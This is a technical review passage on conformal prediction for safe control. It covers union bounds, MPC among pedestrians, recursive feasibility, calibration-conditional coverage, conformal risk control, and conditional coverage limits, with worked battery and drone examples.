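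The search is hard because it involves both a maximum and a quantile. Cleaveland and colleagues write it as a mixed-integer problem and prove that a version without the integer variables has the same optimal value. For pedestrian paths and the altitude of an F-16 fighter jet, they report much smaller regions than the union bound gives. Vogel and colleagues object that the problem grows quickly with the number of samples. They instead scale each step's error by its estimated covariance, which takes almost no computation.

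Weighting doesn't always beat the union bound. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) compared the weighted maximum with the union bound on learned policies in simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and flying a drone. They used 1,000 calibration runs, 100 of them to fit the weights. The two methods certified almost the same probability of safety in most cases, and the union bound did better for a drone moving in two dimensions. Ma and colleagues attribute this to error bounds that stayed similar over time, which made the best weights nearly equal. That can only be part of the explanation, because equal weights give the plain maximum score, not the union bound. Weakly clustered errors would explain the rest, because they make the union bound close to exact.

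### A car at an intersection full of pedestrians

Lindemann and colleagues brought these run-level bounds into MPC in their 2023 paper on planning among pedestrians. Their controller has an exact model of the vehicle's dynamics, so only the pedestrians' future positions are uncertain, and a neural network predicts those.

The guarantee assumes that the recorded pedestrian paths were drawn independently from the same distribution as the paths the car will meet, and that the car's movements do not change that distribution. The second assumption rules out pedestrians who react to the car. The constraint function must also be Lipschitz continuous in the pedestrians' positions, as distance is.

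The symbol q(s|t) denotes the margin on a prediction made at step t about step s. Lindemann and colleagues compute each margin at level α/T and prove two theorems.

The open-loop theorem covers a controller that plans once at the start and follows the plan to the end. The planner tightens the constraint at each step s by L·q(s|0), where L is the Lipschitz constant. If all T errors stay within their margins, the car is safe at all T steps, and by the union bound this happens with probability at least 1 − α. Predictions for the distant future are poor, so the margins become so large that the car takes long detours or the planner finds no route at all.

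The closed-loop theorem covers MPC. Because the car carries out only the first action of each plan, its safety at step t + 1 depends only on the error in the prediction made at step t. A run of T steps has T of these one-step-ahead errors, so the union bound again gives 1 − α. The planner still constrains later steps for foresight, but the safety proof doesn't use those constraints. The theorem assumes that the planning problem has a solution at every step.

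In the first experiment, a robot moved for 20 steps of an eighth of a second among three simulated pedestrians, with α = 0.05. The network trained on 2,000 recorded scenes, and calibration used another 2,000. In 498 of 500 test scenes, every prediction made at the start stayed within its margin. If the errors had been independent across steps, this would have happened in about 476 scenes, so the errors were clearly clustered and the union bound was conservative. Replanning reduced the average cost, a measure of speed and distance, from 414 to 367.

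The second experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator. Four pedestrians with random starting points, destinations and speeds crossed an intersection while the car drove through it for 30 seconds. The car replanned twice a second, looking five seconds ahead. Lindemann and colleagues recorded 2,600 scenes and used 1,000 for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. The car violated the safety distance in one of the 100 test runs. The one-step-ahead errors stayed within their margins 99.985% of the time, above the required 99.83%.

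The controller in CARLA differed from the one in the theorem in several ways:

- The run had 60 steps, but the margins used α/30 at each step, because calibration data were scarce. At α/60, every margin would have been the largest of 1,500 errors. Over 60 steps, the union bound then supports 90% safety, not 95%.
- For predictions a given number of steps ahead, Lindemann and colleagues found similar margins at different times in the run and used the smallest of them throughout.
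- The planner's simplified vehicle model did not match the simulator's car. They let the planner violate a constraint at a penalty so that it would always return a plan.

The single violation is better read as encouraging evidence about a practical controller based on the closed-loop theorem than as confirmation of the theorem, which is how the paper presents it. One violation in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate from nearly zero to about 5%. The pedestrians also followed recorded paths, so they could not react to the car.

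### How one-step errors compound

Many learned controllers have only a learned model of one step, so they predict further ahead by feeding the model's output back in as its next input, as Ma and colleagues do. Each step adds a new error and carries forward the earlier ones. A planner with an exact model of its vehicle avoids this problem.

Suppose a system multiplies its state by 1.1 at each step, x⁺ = 1.1x, and the model's prediction is off by 0.1 each time, always in the same direction. After one step the deviation is 0.1. After two it is 1.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.21, and after ten it is

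0.1 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹) = 1.1¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 1.6.

That is sixteen times the one-step error, so a margin of 0.1 calibrated on single steps would be far too small by the end of the plan.

| Factor per step | Largest deviation after 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.59 | 5.73 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Feedback can lower the factor from 1.1 to 0.9 if the controller measures the deviation and subtracts 0.2 times its value at each step. The deviation then never exceeds 1, however long the run. Many of these controllers therefore combine a planned sequence of actions with a correction equal to a fixed multiple of the deviation from the plan.

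An engineer can turn compounding errors into a margin in two ways. The first is to bound the one-step error and calculate the worst deviation it could cause, as in the table. This is safe, but it assumes that all the errors push in the same direction. If each error were independently +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the typical deviation after ten steps would be about 0.5, not 1.6. The second is to have the model predict complete runs, compare them with the actual runs, and use the deviations as scores. These deviations already reflect any accumulation or cancellation of errors. Natraj and colleagues use the second method to calibrate the gap between nominal and true trajectories.

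*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, by Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues, tests both methods on a simulated object with a position and a velocity, subject to random disturbances for 100 steps. Scoring whole runs by their largest deviation kept the state within its limits in 99.11% of 10,000 new runs, against a target of 95%. With the other method, which bounds the disturbances and derives a region that the deviation cannot leave, no run violated a limit, but the margin on the control input was about three and a half times as large. The two methods also used different feedback corrections, so how they propagate errors doesn't explain the whole difference.

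### Will there still be a plan at the next step?

The closed-loop theorem for the pedestrian planner assumes that a plan exists at every step. If no plan exists at some step, the controller has no certified action to take and the guarantee no longer holds. Control engineers call a scheme recursively feasible if the existence of a plan at one step guarantees that one will exist at the next.

In ordinary MPC without uncertainty, the controller can drop the action it has just carried out and keep the rest of the old plan, which still satisfies the constraints. With conformal margins, the old plan can fail because the constraints change as the predictions and margins are updated. Suppose a robot has to reach the 2.9 m mark of a corridor at step 20. At the start, the network predicts that a pedestrian will be at 5 m at that step, with a margin of 2 m, so the robot must avoid everything from 3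 m to 7 m and can still reach its destination. At step 2, the network revises its prediction to 4.5 m, with a smaller margin of 1.9 m. The forbidden stretch now runs from 2.6 m to 6.4 m and includes the destination. The old plan is no longer valid, and the controller may have no valid plan to replace it.

Lindemann and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume feasibility when the pedestrians' positions don't change too much from one step to the next, since margins usually shrink as an event approaches. But a smaller margin doesn't help if the prediction shifts by more than the margin shrinks. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which plans with conformal regions adjusted for changed surroundings, still proves closed-loop safety only if the planning problem is feasible at each step.

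Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, remove it for missions of fixed length. Their planner plans to the end of the mission, so its horizon shrinks by one step each time it plans. It also keeps all its earlier predictions. In the corridor, if both the old and the new prediction are within their margins, the pedestrian must be where the two stretches overlap, between 3 m and 6.4 m, so the destination at 2.9 m is still safe. The planner therefore accepts a position if at least one prediction made so far, with its margin, shows it to be safe.

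With this rule, a new prediction can add permitted positions but never remove any, so the rest of the old plan stays valid. If a plan exists at the start, one is guaranteed to exist at every later step.

The rule is safe only if every prediction in the run is within its margin, including those made long in advance. For 20 steps, there are 210 pairs of a prediction time and a target time. Covering them all with a union bound at α = 0.1 would take at least 2,099 calibration runs, and Stamouli and colleagues had 610. They instead score each run by its largest error over all 210 pairs, after dividing each error by the largest error for the same pair in the training data. The training errors set only the relative sizes of the margins, and the separate calibration runs determine the quantile.

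The new margins were smaller, as intended, and contained all the errors in 973 of 1,000 test scenes, compared with 984 for the 2023 method. However, a maximum score at α = 0.1 should cover about 900 scenes, give or take 30, so the calibration and test scenes may not have been fully comparable. Stamouli and colleagues also ran both controllers on one scene. The older controller could no longer find a plan at step 2, when a revised prediction put the destination inside a pedestrian's unsafe area, while the new one had a plan throughout. This confirms that the problem can occur, but one scene is not enough to estimate how often.

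A drawback of the method is that the robot may move to a place that its latest prediction marks as unsafe because an older prediction marked it as free. This is justified as long as every prediction's error stays within its margin. In runs where an error exceeds its margin, the planner may be relying on that prediction.

### Joint guarantees for linear systems

The strongest results so far concern linear systems with added random disturbances,

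x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w,

where x is the state, u the control input and w the disturbance. The engineer splits the state into a planned part z and a deviation e, and sets the input to the planned input plus a correction Ke. The deviation then follows its own equation, e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w, which doesn't contain the plan. The engineer can replay recorded disturbances through this equation and obtain valid calibration runs before choosing a single action.

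Vlahakis and colleagues used this for a plan made once at the start. They had 100 calibration runs of 100 steps each, whereas the union bound would have required at least 1,999 runs. They also compared the method with scenario optimisation, which needed 5,739 samples and more than an hour of computation for the desired guarantee. Computing conformal scores for the same number of samples took under four seconds. The comparison somewhat favours the conformal method, because scenario optimisation gave a stricter kind of guarantee, with an explicit confidence level for the sample drawn.

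Vogel and colleagues extended the approach to MPC and proved recursive feasibility. Most MPC schemes start each new plan from the measured state, so a disturbance can push the starting point to a state with no valid plan. Vogel and colleagues start instead from the state that the previous plan predicted. If the plan had the battery at 42.0 °C and the sensor reads 42.6 °C, planning continues from 42.0 °C. The feedback correction handles the 0.6 °C difference, which the margin already allows for. The measurement still affects the plan through the cost function that the controller minimises. Because the horizon doesn't shrink, each new plan also needs one more step at the end. That step comes from a terminal set, which is a region where a known control rule keeps the planned state within the tightened limits indefinitely.

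In 1,000 new simulated runs of an inverted pendulum with noisy measurements, each lasting 100 steps, the deviations stayed within the conformal region in 92.3% of runs, against a target of 90%. The pendulum stayed within its limits in 99% of runs. This figure is higher mainly because the pendulum was steered to a point well inside its limits, where many large deviations do no harm. Replanning lowered the average cost by only 1.9% compared with planning once at the start. The method requires samples of both the disturbances and the measurement noise, which an engineer who sees only noisy measurements would have to estimate separately.

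Calafiore's controller starts from the measured state, as is more usual. It calibrates a "tube", a set that contains the whole sequence of deviations over the planning horizon with high probability. For recursive feasibility, the tube's shape must also satisfy a condition that ensures the old plan, moved forward by one step, still fits after a new measurement. In simulations, the tube needed less tightening than union-bound margins.

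The region used by Vogel and colleagues covers the entire run, so replanning doesn't raise the bound on the probability of failure. Calafiore's tube covers one planning horizon, and a union bound over successive plans extends the guarantee to a longer deployment. If each tube may fail with probability 1%, the bound on the probability that any tube fails is 20% after 20 plans and 100% after 100 plans, when it no longer guarantees anything. Calafiore states that neither the tube nor the union bound guarantees safety over an unlimited time, which would require a deterministic backup controller.

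All three methods require the deviation to evolve independently of the plan. With a nonlinear model, such as a neural network, the prediction error can depend on the states and inputs the planner chooses. Calibration on complete runs still works if the feedback policy is fixed, but Calafiore leaves open how to combine this calibration with recursive feasibility for nonlinear systems.

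## What does the stated probability mean?

Suppose a car maker calibrates the battery margin on 100 logged intervals at α = 0.1 and installs it in every car it sells. The rank argument gives a probability of at least 90% that the next error stays below the margin. This probability is an average over two draws, the 100 calibration intervals and the new interval. But the car maker draws the calibration intervals only once. If they happen to be unusually easy to predict, every car gets a margin that is too small, and more than 10% of the errors in those cars can exceed it.

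Marginal coverage is the average over both draws, while calibration-conditional coverage is the coverage of the one margin actually computed. The rank argument proves a bound only for marginal coverage.

### How unlucky can a calibration set be?

To see how much coverage varies between calibration sets, replace each score by its percentile, the fraction of all possible scores that lie below it. If the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, their percentiles are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution was. The coverage of q is its own percentile, and q is the k-th smallest score. Coverage therefore behaves like the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a beta distribution:

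coverage of q ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

For n = 100 and α = 0.1, k is 91 and the distribution is Beta(91, 10), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About 45% of calibration sets give a margin that covers less than 90% of new errors, and between 5% and 6% give one that covers less than 85%. For n = 1,000, the standard deviation falls to just under 0.01.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook that the beta distribution becomes a lower bound if scores can tie, so ties again make the guarantee conservative. The result is older than conformal prediction. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives it from Wilks' tolerance limits, a classical method for finding a range that contains a given share of a population.

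Marginal coverage is an average over calibration sets, so how well it describes a controller's long-run record depends on how often the engineer recalibrates. It works fairly well for a warehouse robot that gets a new margin from new data every morning, because the robot uses many calibration sets over time. If a fleet of cars shares one margin for ten years, its record depends on a single calibration set and may differ from the average.

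The spread also affects how to read test results. If engineers calibrate on 100 cases and test on another 100, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, and the two sets contribute about equally to it. A measured coverage between about 82% and 98% is therefore consistent with a correctly computed 90% margin. To check the theory, Lindemann and colleagues draw many calibration sets, test each on many new cases and plot the distribution of the resulting coverages, which should resemble the beta distribution.

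### Confidence in the margin actually computed

An engineer can't rule out an unlucky calibration set but can limit its probability to a chosen β. The requirement is then that, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the calibration set, q covers at least 1 − α of new errors. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that split conformal prediction meets this requirement if the engineer computes the quantile at a higher level:

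1 − α + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)).

The added term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent yes-or-no observations is likely to stray from its expected value. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives a short proof, presented here with the correction included. The true 1 − α quantile is the value that a fraction 1 − α of all errors stay below. If the engineer raises the level by γ, the computed margin can fall below the true quantile only if at least a fraction 1 − α + γ of the calibration scores lie below that quantile. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the observed fraction must exceed its expected value by at least γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most e^(−2nγ²). Setting this bound equal to β and solving for γ gives the correction.

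For β = 0.05 and n = 100, the correction is 0.12, which raises the required level to 1.02. No score can reach that level, so the margin is infinite. With 1,000 scores, the correction is 0.039 and the level is about 0.94, so the margin is the 940th smallest score instead of the 901st. The margin is finite only if the correction is smaller than α, which requires about 150 scores for α = 0.1 and about 15,000 for α = 0.01.

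Most of that cost comes from Hoeffding's inequality and not from the requirement. Vovk also gives an exact form. The margin falls short only if at least k of the n scores lie below the true quantile, and the number that do so follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability 1 − α. The engineer can simply take the smallest k for which

P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ β.

For n = 100 this is the 96th smallest score, so the margin is finite. For the 99 battery intervals in the earlier example, it is the 95th, which raises the margin from 1.8 °C to 2.3 °C. That seems a small increase for a guarantee about the margin the cars will actually use.

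Duchi's bound lies between the exact form and Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no observation can have, 1/4. Duchi's bound uses the variance of an event with probability α, which is α(1−α), or 0.09 for α = 0.1. The table gives the rank of the score that each method selects for β = 0.05.

| n | α | Marginal | Exact binomial | Duchi | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
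| 100 | 0.1 | 91 | 96 | 99 | infinite |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 901 | 916 | 925 | 940 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 991 | 996 | 999 | infinite |

The exact form needs enough scores n to satisfy (1−α)ⁿ ≤ β, the condition for the largest score to be enough. The minimum is 29 scores for α = 0.1 and 299 for α = 0.01, compared with 9 and 99 for marginal coverage. Lindemann and colleagues use marginal guarantees throughout their survey but note that changing the quantile level makes any of its control methods calibration-conditional. The square-root formulas are convenient for proofs, but the exact form is the better default for a working controller because it takes one line of code.

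All these results assume independent scores, a stronger condition than exchangeability, and apply only to split conformal prediction. Full conformal prediction has no such guarantee in general.

Scenario optimisation has the same structure. In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) treat the choice of q as a scenario problem with one unknown, the smallest number that is at least as large as every score left after discarding the few largest. They recover the standard conformal guarantee this way and analyse the calibration-conditional form with the same tools. For a single margin, the two methods therefore differ largely in terminology.

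### When the score is only pass or fail

An engineer who wants to know how often a particular controller and margin break the limit can fix both, run n independent trials and count the failures. The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, then gives a confidence bound on the true failure rate. If none of 100 trials fails, the true rate is at most 3% with 95% confidence, because a controller with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 100 without a failure.

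Some control papers have used calibration-conditional conformal prediction for this purpose, with a score that is in effect 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one. Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that the theorem doesn't support this use. With such scores, the prediction for a new run can only be "safe" or "either safe or unsafe", and the second is always right because it covers both outcomes.

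Their example has two calibration runs, and the prediction is "safe" unless both fail, in which case it allows for either outcome. Suppose the controller fails 30% of the time and the target is 20%. The prediction then reaches 80% coverage only when both calibration runs fail, which happens with probability 9%. This satisfies the theorem, which guarantees only 4% here, but only because the prediction rules nothing out in those cases. If one run fails and the other succeeds, the prediction is "safe", and an engineer might conclude that the failure rate is at most 20% when it is still 30%.

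Coppola and Mazo find this reasoning in three 2024 papers on certifying autonomous systems. In one of them, the levels depended on the calibration results, although the theorem requires the engineer to fix them beforehand. The mistake may have little practical effect. Vovk had already pointed out that the bound for a counted number of failures uses the same binomial function as the conformal bound, so an engineer who puts the observed count into that function may well get a correct Clopper–Pearson bound. But that bound follows from Clopper and Pearson's theorem, not the conformal one.

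### Missions for which the margin leaves no plan

Even with 90% coverage overall, the failures can be concentrated in one group. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a stated error rate of 5% that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. For a controller, an important group is the set of missions it actually carries out.

A margin can be so large that no plan satisfies the tightened constraint. A delivery drone then stays on the ground. Let s be the fraction of missions that have a plan. The probability that the error exceeds q in a mission that has one is

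P(error > q and solvable) / P(solvable) ≤ α/s.

If α = 0.1 and 40% of missions are solvable, the bound on the share of flown missions with errors above the margin is 25%. Out of 1,000 missions, 100 may have errors above the margin, and all 100 could be among the 400 that the drone flies. If fewer than 10% of missions are solvable, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no protection.

Whether violations concentrate in the solvable missions depends on what makes a mission unsolvable. For the battery, no coolant flow is acceptable on hot days and steep climbs. Those intervals are probably also the hardest to predict, so the remaining ones would have fewer violations than average. For the drone, cluttered missions may be unsolvable while those across open ground remain solvable. If the open routes are longer and faster, the model's errors have more time to build up, and the solvable missions would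 have more violations than average.

The probability also depends on whether the operator counts collisions per requested mission or per flight. A drone that stays on the ground can't hit anything, so collisions still affect at most 10% of the missions customers request. An operator who counts collisions per flight can rely only on the 25% figure. Counting declined cases doesn't help in the battery example, since a car halfway up a mountain can't decline the next interval.

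An engineer can repair this by calibrating only on solvable missions. Solvability depends on the margin, which depends on the calibration, so the engineer first fixes a trial margin, say 2 m, and keeps only the calibration missions that have a plan with that margin. If the quantile of their scores is at most 2 m, the drone can use the 2 m margin on new missions that also have such a plan. Vovk proved that calibration within a category is valid if the rule for sorting cases doesn't depend on the calibration set. The engineer should use a calibration-conditional quantile here, because the decision to fly at all depends on the calibration result. The repair also requires more data. If 40% of missions are solvable, it takes about 250 missions to get 100 scores.

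*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) applies the same idea to optimisation with learned constraints. It calibrates separately for decisions that truly satisfy the constraint and for those that don't, so the failures can't all fall in one group. Engineers can make the groups smaller, but they can't guarantee coverage at each particular state without further assumptions.

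### A guarantee over planning problems

The guarantee in the quadrotor study by Natraj and colleagues applies to planning problems drawn at random from one distribution, where each problem consists of a start, a goal region, a set of obstacles and a time limit. The 90% probability is an average over these problems, and Natraj and colleagues state that it doesn't apply to each task separately.

Because the margin changes the plan, their score for a problem M is a worst case over all the plans the planner might pick:

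R(M) = the largest distance ‖x_t − x̂_t‖ at any time t, over every control sequence that solves M according to the nominal model.

Here x_t is the true state and x̂_t the predicted one. The planner enlarges every obstacle by q and shrinks the goal region by q. Any plan that solves this harder problem also solves the original one under the nominal model, so the worst case covers it. If R(M) is at most q, the true machine avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal, whichever planner is used.

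Nobody can execute every feasible plan, so Natraj and colleagues ran ten per problem and took the largest deviation. A randomised planner generated each one by growing a tree of possible motions from the start until one branch reached the goal. This approximation weakens the proof because the plan used in operation doesn't come from the same procedure as the ten. The planner in operation solves the tightened problem, and its routes stay farther from obstacles. If the procedures were the same, we could safely treat the operating plan as one of the ten, and their maximum would be more than enough. The difference is probably harmless in these experiments, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

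Each problem was a square of 25 by 25 units with five round obstacles and a goal at least 15 units from the start. Natraj and colleagues used 100 calibration problems for each system and another 100 for testing, and set the target probability at levels from 30% to 90%. Besides the quadrotor, they simulated a simple car that drives 5% to 20% slower than its nominal model assumes. They reported three measures:

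- Coverage is the share of returned plans for which the machine stayed within q of the predicted path.
- Planner success is the share of problems for which the planner found a plan with the margin, within a fixed number of attempts.
- Task completion is the share of returned plans that reached the goal without a collision.

Coverage was above the target in every case. For the car, the excess grew with the speed error, which Natraj and colleagues attribute to larger deviations and therefore larger margins. Larger deviations can't be the whole reason, because doubling every error would also double the margin and leave coverage unchanged. The worst-of-ten score is a more likely cause, since it means the margin has to cover ten plans when the machine carries out only one.

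As the target rose, planner success fell moderately for the car and stayed high for the quadrotor. The quadrotor completed every returned plan at a target of 90%. At a target of 30%, it still completed about 80% of returned plans, compared with about 55% without a margin. Completion was well above the 30% target because many errors above q do no harm.

The theorem covers all problems, including those the planner fails to solve, so these results should strictly be compared with an error rate of α/s. For instance, if the planner solved 80% of problems at a target of 90%, the theorem would allow errors above q in up to 12.5% of the returned plans. The measured results were better than that, so errors above q were evidently not concentrated in the solvable problems here. However, the sample is small, and even 100 successes in 100 flights are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%. Natraj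 and colleagues leave for future work the question of what to do when no plan exists.

### How badly is the limit broken?

Coverage measures how often errors exceed the margin, not by how much. The largest of the 99 battery errors was 4.1 °C, but the 90% margin would still be 1.8 °C if that error had been 41 °C. A 90% guarantee therefore doesn't distinguish between a pack that peaks at 46 °C, which wears a little faster, and one that peaks at 85 °C, which may be close to catching fire.

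Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the yes-or-no question with a loss, a number that says how bad the outcome was. The method bounds the loss's expected value. Write Lᵢ(m) for the loss in calibration case i when the margin is m. The loss must never exceed some number B, and a larger margin must never increase it. For a target r, the engineer picks the smallest m that satisfies

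(L₁(m) + … + Lₙ(m) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ r.

The expected loss in the next case is then at most r. To see why, suppose the engineer could also observe the new case's loss, and chose the smallest margin at which all n + 1 losses average at most r. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that margin is at most r. The engineer can't observe the new loss, and so assumes the worst value, B. This never makes the margin smaller, and a larger margin never increases the loss.

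If the loss is 1 when the error exceeds m and 0 otherwise, the rule selects exactly the conformal quantile, so conformal prediction is a special case of this rule.

For the battery, the loss could be the number of degrees by which the error exceeds the margin, capped at B = 10 °C, with a target average of 0.2 °C. Suppose the nine errors above 1.8 °C were 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.6, 2.9, 3.3 and 4.1 °C. With m = 1.8 °C, they exceed the margin by a total of 7.2 °C, and (7.2 + 10)/100 is 0.17, so the margin meets the target. If the worst error had been 9 °C, the same calculation would give 0.22 and the margin would have to rise to about 2.1 °C, although the conformal quantile would still be 1.8 °C.

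A bound on the average also limits how often large overshoots happen, by Markov's inequality. If the average is at most 0.2 °C, the overshoot reaches 2 °C in at most 10% of intervals and 5 °C in at most 4%. But the average counts any overshoot above the cap B = 10 °C as 10 °C, even one of 40 °C, and the bound permits overshoots at or above the cap in up to 2% of intervals. The engineer therefore needs a physical reason to believe that overshoots can't exceed B, or at least that larger ones are no worse than B. The guarantee is still marginal, and a low average may include rare disasters among many harmless intervals.

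The condition that more margin never makes things worse holds for a prediction error but can fail for a whole manoeuvre. For example, a robot that gives one pedestrian more room may move into the path of another. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B whatever the target. Their simplest remedy replaces the loss at each margin with the worst loss at that margin or any larger one, which is safe but often wasteful. The guarantee in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) depends instead on how much the chosen margin changes when the data change slightly. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds how far the expected loss can exceed the target, and that excess shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of calibration cases.

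*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to set the margin in a control barrier function for a robot among pedestrians. The loss is the amount by which the error in the predicted barrier condition exceeds the margin. The paper uses Markov's inequality to convert the bound on the average loss into a probability, which requires a large addition to the margin. To keep the failure probability to at most 1% per time step, the robot must add 100 times the permitted average loss.

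In simulated crowds, a robot without a margin collided with someone in 38.8% of runs. A fixed margin lowered this to 10.2%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 31.6% of runs. A margin that changed with the situation lowered collisions to 3.0%, and the robot reached its goal in 84.8% of runs. The changing margin had a slightly higher rate of safety violations than the fixed one (53.2% against 49.0%) but less than a third of the collisions, so judging by violations alone would wrongly have made the fixed margin look safer. The formal guarantee doesn't fully extend to the changing margin, because a neural network chose it at each moment by imitating margins computed in advance.

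An average over all outcomes may still be too lenient for rare accidents. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. For the battery, the ten largest errors average about 2.5 °C, and would average 3.0 °C if the largest were 9 °C. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) extends conformal risk control to CVaR and related measures by giving bad outcomes more weight in the average. The proof requires the true distribution of losses to set those weights, but in practice the distribution is estimated from a separate set of 100 samples, so the guarantee is approximate.

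Eom and Ersal tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid an oncoming obstacle, using a predictor that was wrong by half a metre in each direction. A standard controller that also used CVaR but treated the predictions as correct avoided the obstacle in 67.5% of 1,000 runs, compared with all 1,000 when the conformal margin was added. The share of runs that exceeded the CVaR limit fell from 52.9% to 6.0%. It didn't reach zero because the guarantee averages over all obstacle paths, while Eom and Ersal checked the limit separately for each path. They did not compare their margin with an ordinary conformal one, which would also have compensated for the predictor's bias, so the experiment is better evidence for calibration than for CVaR.

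## What if the model's own uncertainty estimate is wrong?

So far the battery's margin has been the same number of degrees in every interval. Most predictors do better in some conditions than in others, and many learned models return an estimate of their own error, σ̂(x), with each prediction. Here x stands for everything the controller knows when it chooses an action. A Gaussian process calculates σ̂ from its formulas, and a neural network can learn it as a second output. To enlarge the margin where the model expects to do badly, the engineer divides each calibration error by σ̂:

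score = |y − ŷ| / σ̂(x),

or (y − ŷ)/σ̂(x) for a limit on one side. If q is the conformal quantile of these normalised scores, the margin in a new interval is qσ̂(x), and the controller imposes ŷ + qσ̂(x) ≤ 45. The rank argument still holds as long as the engineer fits σ̂ without the calibration set.

### A model that is overconfident everywhere

If σ̂ is half what it should be in every state, every score doubles, so q doubles and the margin qσ̂(x) stays the same. Any other constant factor cancels in the same way. Such errors do not cancel in the Gaussian margin κσ̂. If the true standard deviation is 2 °C and the model reports 1 °C, the 90% margin falls from 2.6 °C to 1.3 °C and protects only about 74% of intervals.

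Recent controllers rely on this correction. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) replaces a Gaussian process with a faster approximation that usually underestimates its own error, then corrects the estimate with a conformal quantile. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans in a compressed representation of camera images. Its network outputs a covariance matrix for each state and action, but the method doesn't assume that the matrix is calibrated. It uses the matrix only to shape the error ellipsoid and sets the ellipsoid's size with the conformal quantile.

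The model therefore only has to get the ratios of σ̂ between states right. That can still be difficult, as Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) explain in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*. The engineer has to fit σ̂ to errors on the training data, which are smaller than errors on new data. If a network has nearly memorised its training data, those errors contain little information about where it will go wrong later. A larger q makes up for σ̂ being too small overall, but it can't correct its ratios between states. If errors are equally large everywhere, estimating σ̂ only adds noise and makes the margins larger than a constant margin would be.

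### A margin that fails wherever prediction is hard

Suppose the network's errors fall into two groups. In 92% of intervals, which are ordinary driving, the pack runs up to 1 °C hotter than predicted. In the other 8%, which are steep climbs on hot days, it runs 3 to 5 °C hotter. With a large calibration set, a constant 90% margin is just below 1 °C, because ordinary driving alone supplies more than 90% of the errors. This margin covers about 98% of ordinary intervals and none of the climbs, so overall coverage is still the guaranteed 90%.

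The climbs are also where the car most needs the margin. In ordinary driving the pack is usually far below its limit, so an error of 1 °C does no harm. On a hot climb the controller plans up to the tightened limit of about 44 °C, and the pack reaches 47 to 49 °C every time. The car overheats in 8% of all intervals, which is within the permitted 10%, but it overheats on every hot climb.

With little calibration data, the margin depends on luck. A set of 99 intervals contains about eight climbs on average, but about 27% of such sets contain ten or more. In those sets, the 90th smallest error comes from a climb, and the margin rises above 3 °C.

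Using σ̂ can help, but it can also hide the problem if the estimate is bad. In the table, we assume a large calibration set and errors spread evenly within each range, and we take the correct σ̂ to be the average error in each group (0.5 °C and 4 °C).

| σ̂ in ordinary driving and on climbs | q | Margins | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, climbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 1 and 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 and 0.98 °C | 98% | 0% |
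| Correct, 0.5 and 4 | 1.78 | 0.89 and 7.1 °C | 89% | 100% |
| Halved everywhere, 0.25 and 2 | 3.57 | 0.89 and 7.1 °C | 89% | 100% |
| Halved on climbs only, 0.5 and 2 | 1.89 | 0.94 and 3.8 °C | 94% | 39% |
| Quartered on climbs only, 0.5 and 1 | 1.96 | 0.98 and 2.0 °C | 98% | 0% |

Overall coverage is 90% in every row. When σ̂ is too small only on climbs, q barely changes, because few of the scores come from climbs. Even the correct σ̂ gives climbs a larger margin than needed, 7.1 °C when no error there exceeds 5 °C. This is because errors vary less, relative to their average, on climbs than in ordinary driving, so a single q can't suit both.

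### Why no method can cover every state

Ideally the margin would have 90% coverage at each state x separately:

P(y − ŷ ≤ margin(x) | x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) restate the result in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A method that achieves it for every distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every state. In the version by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the method must include each conceivable outcome with probability at least 1 − α.

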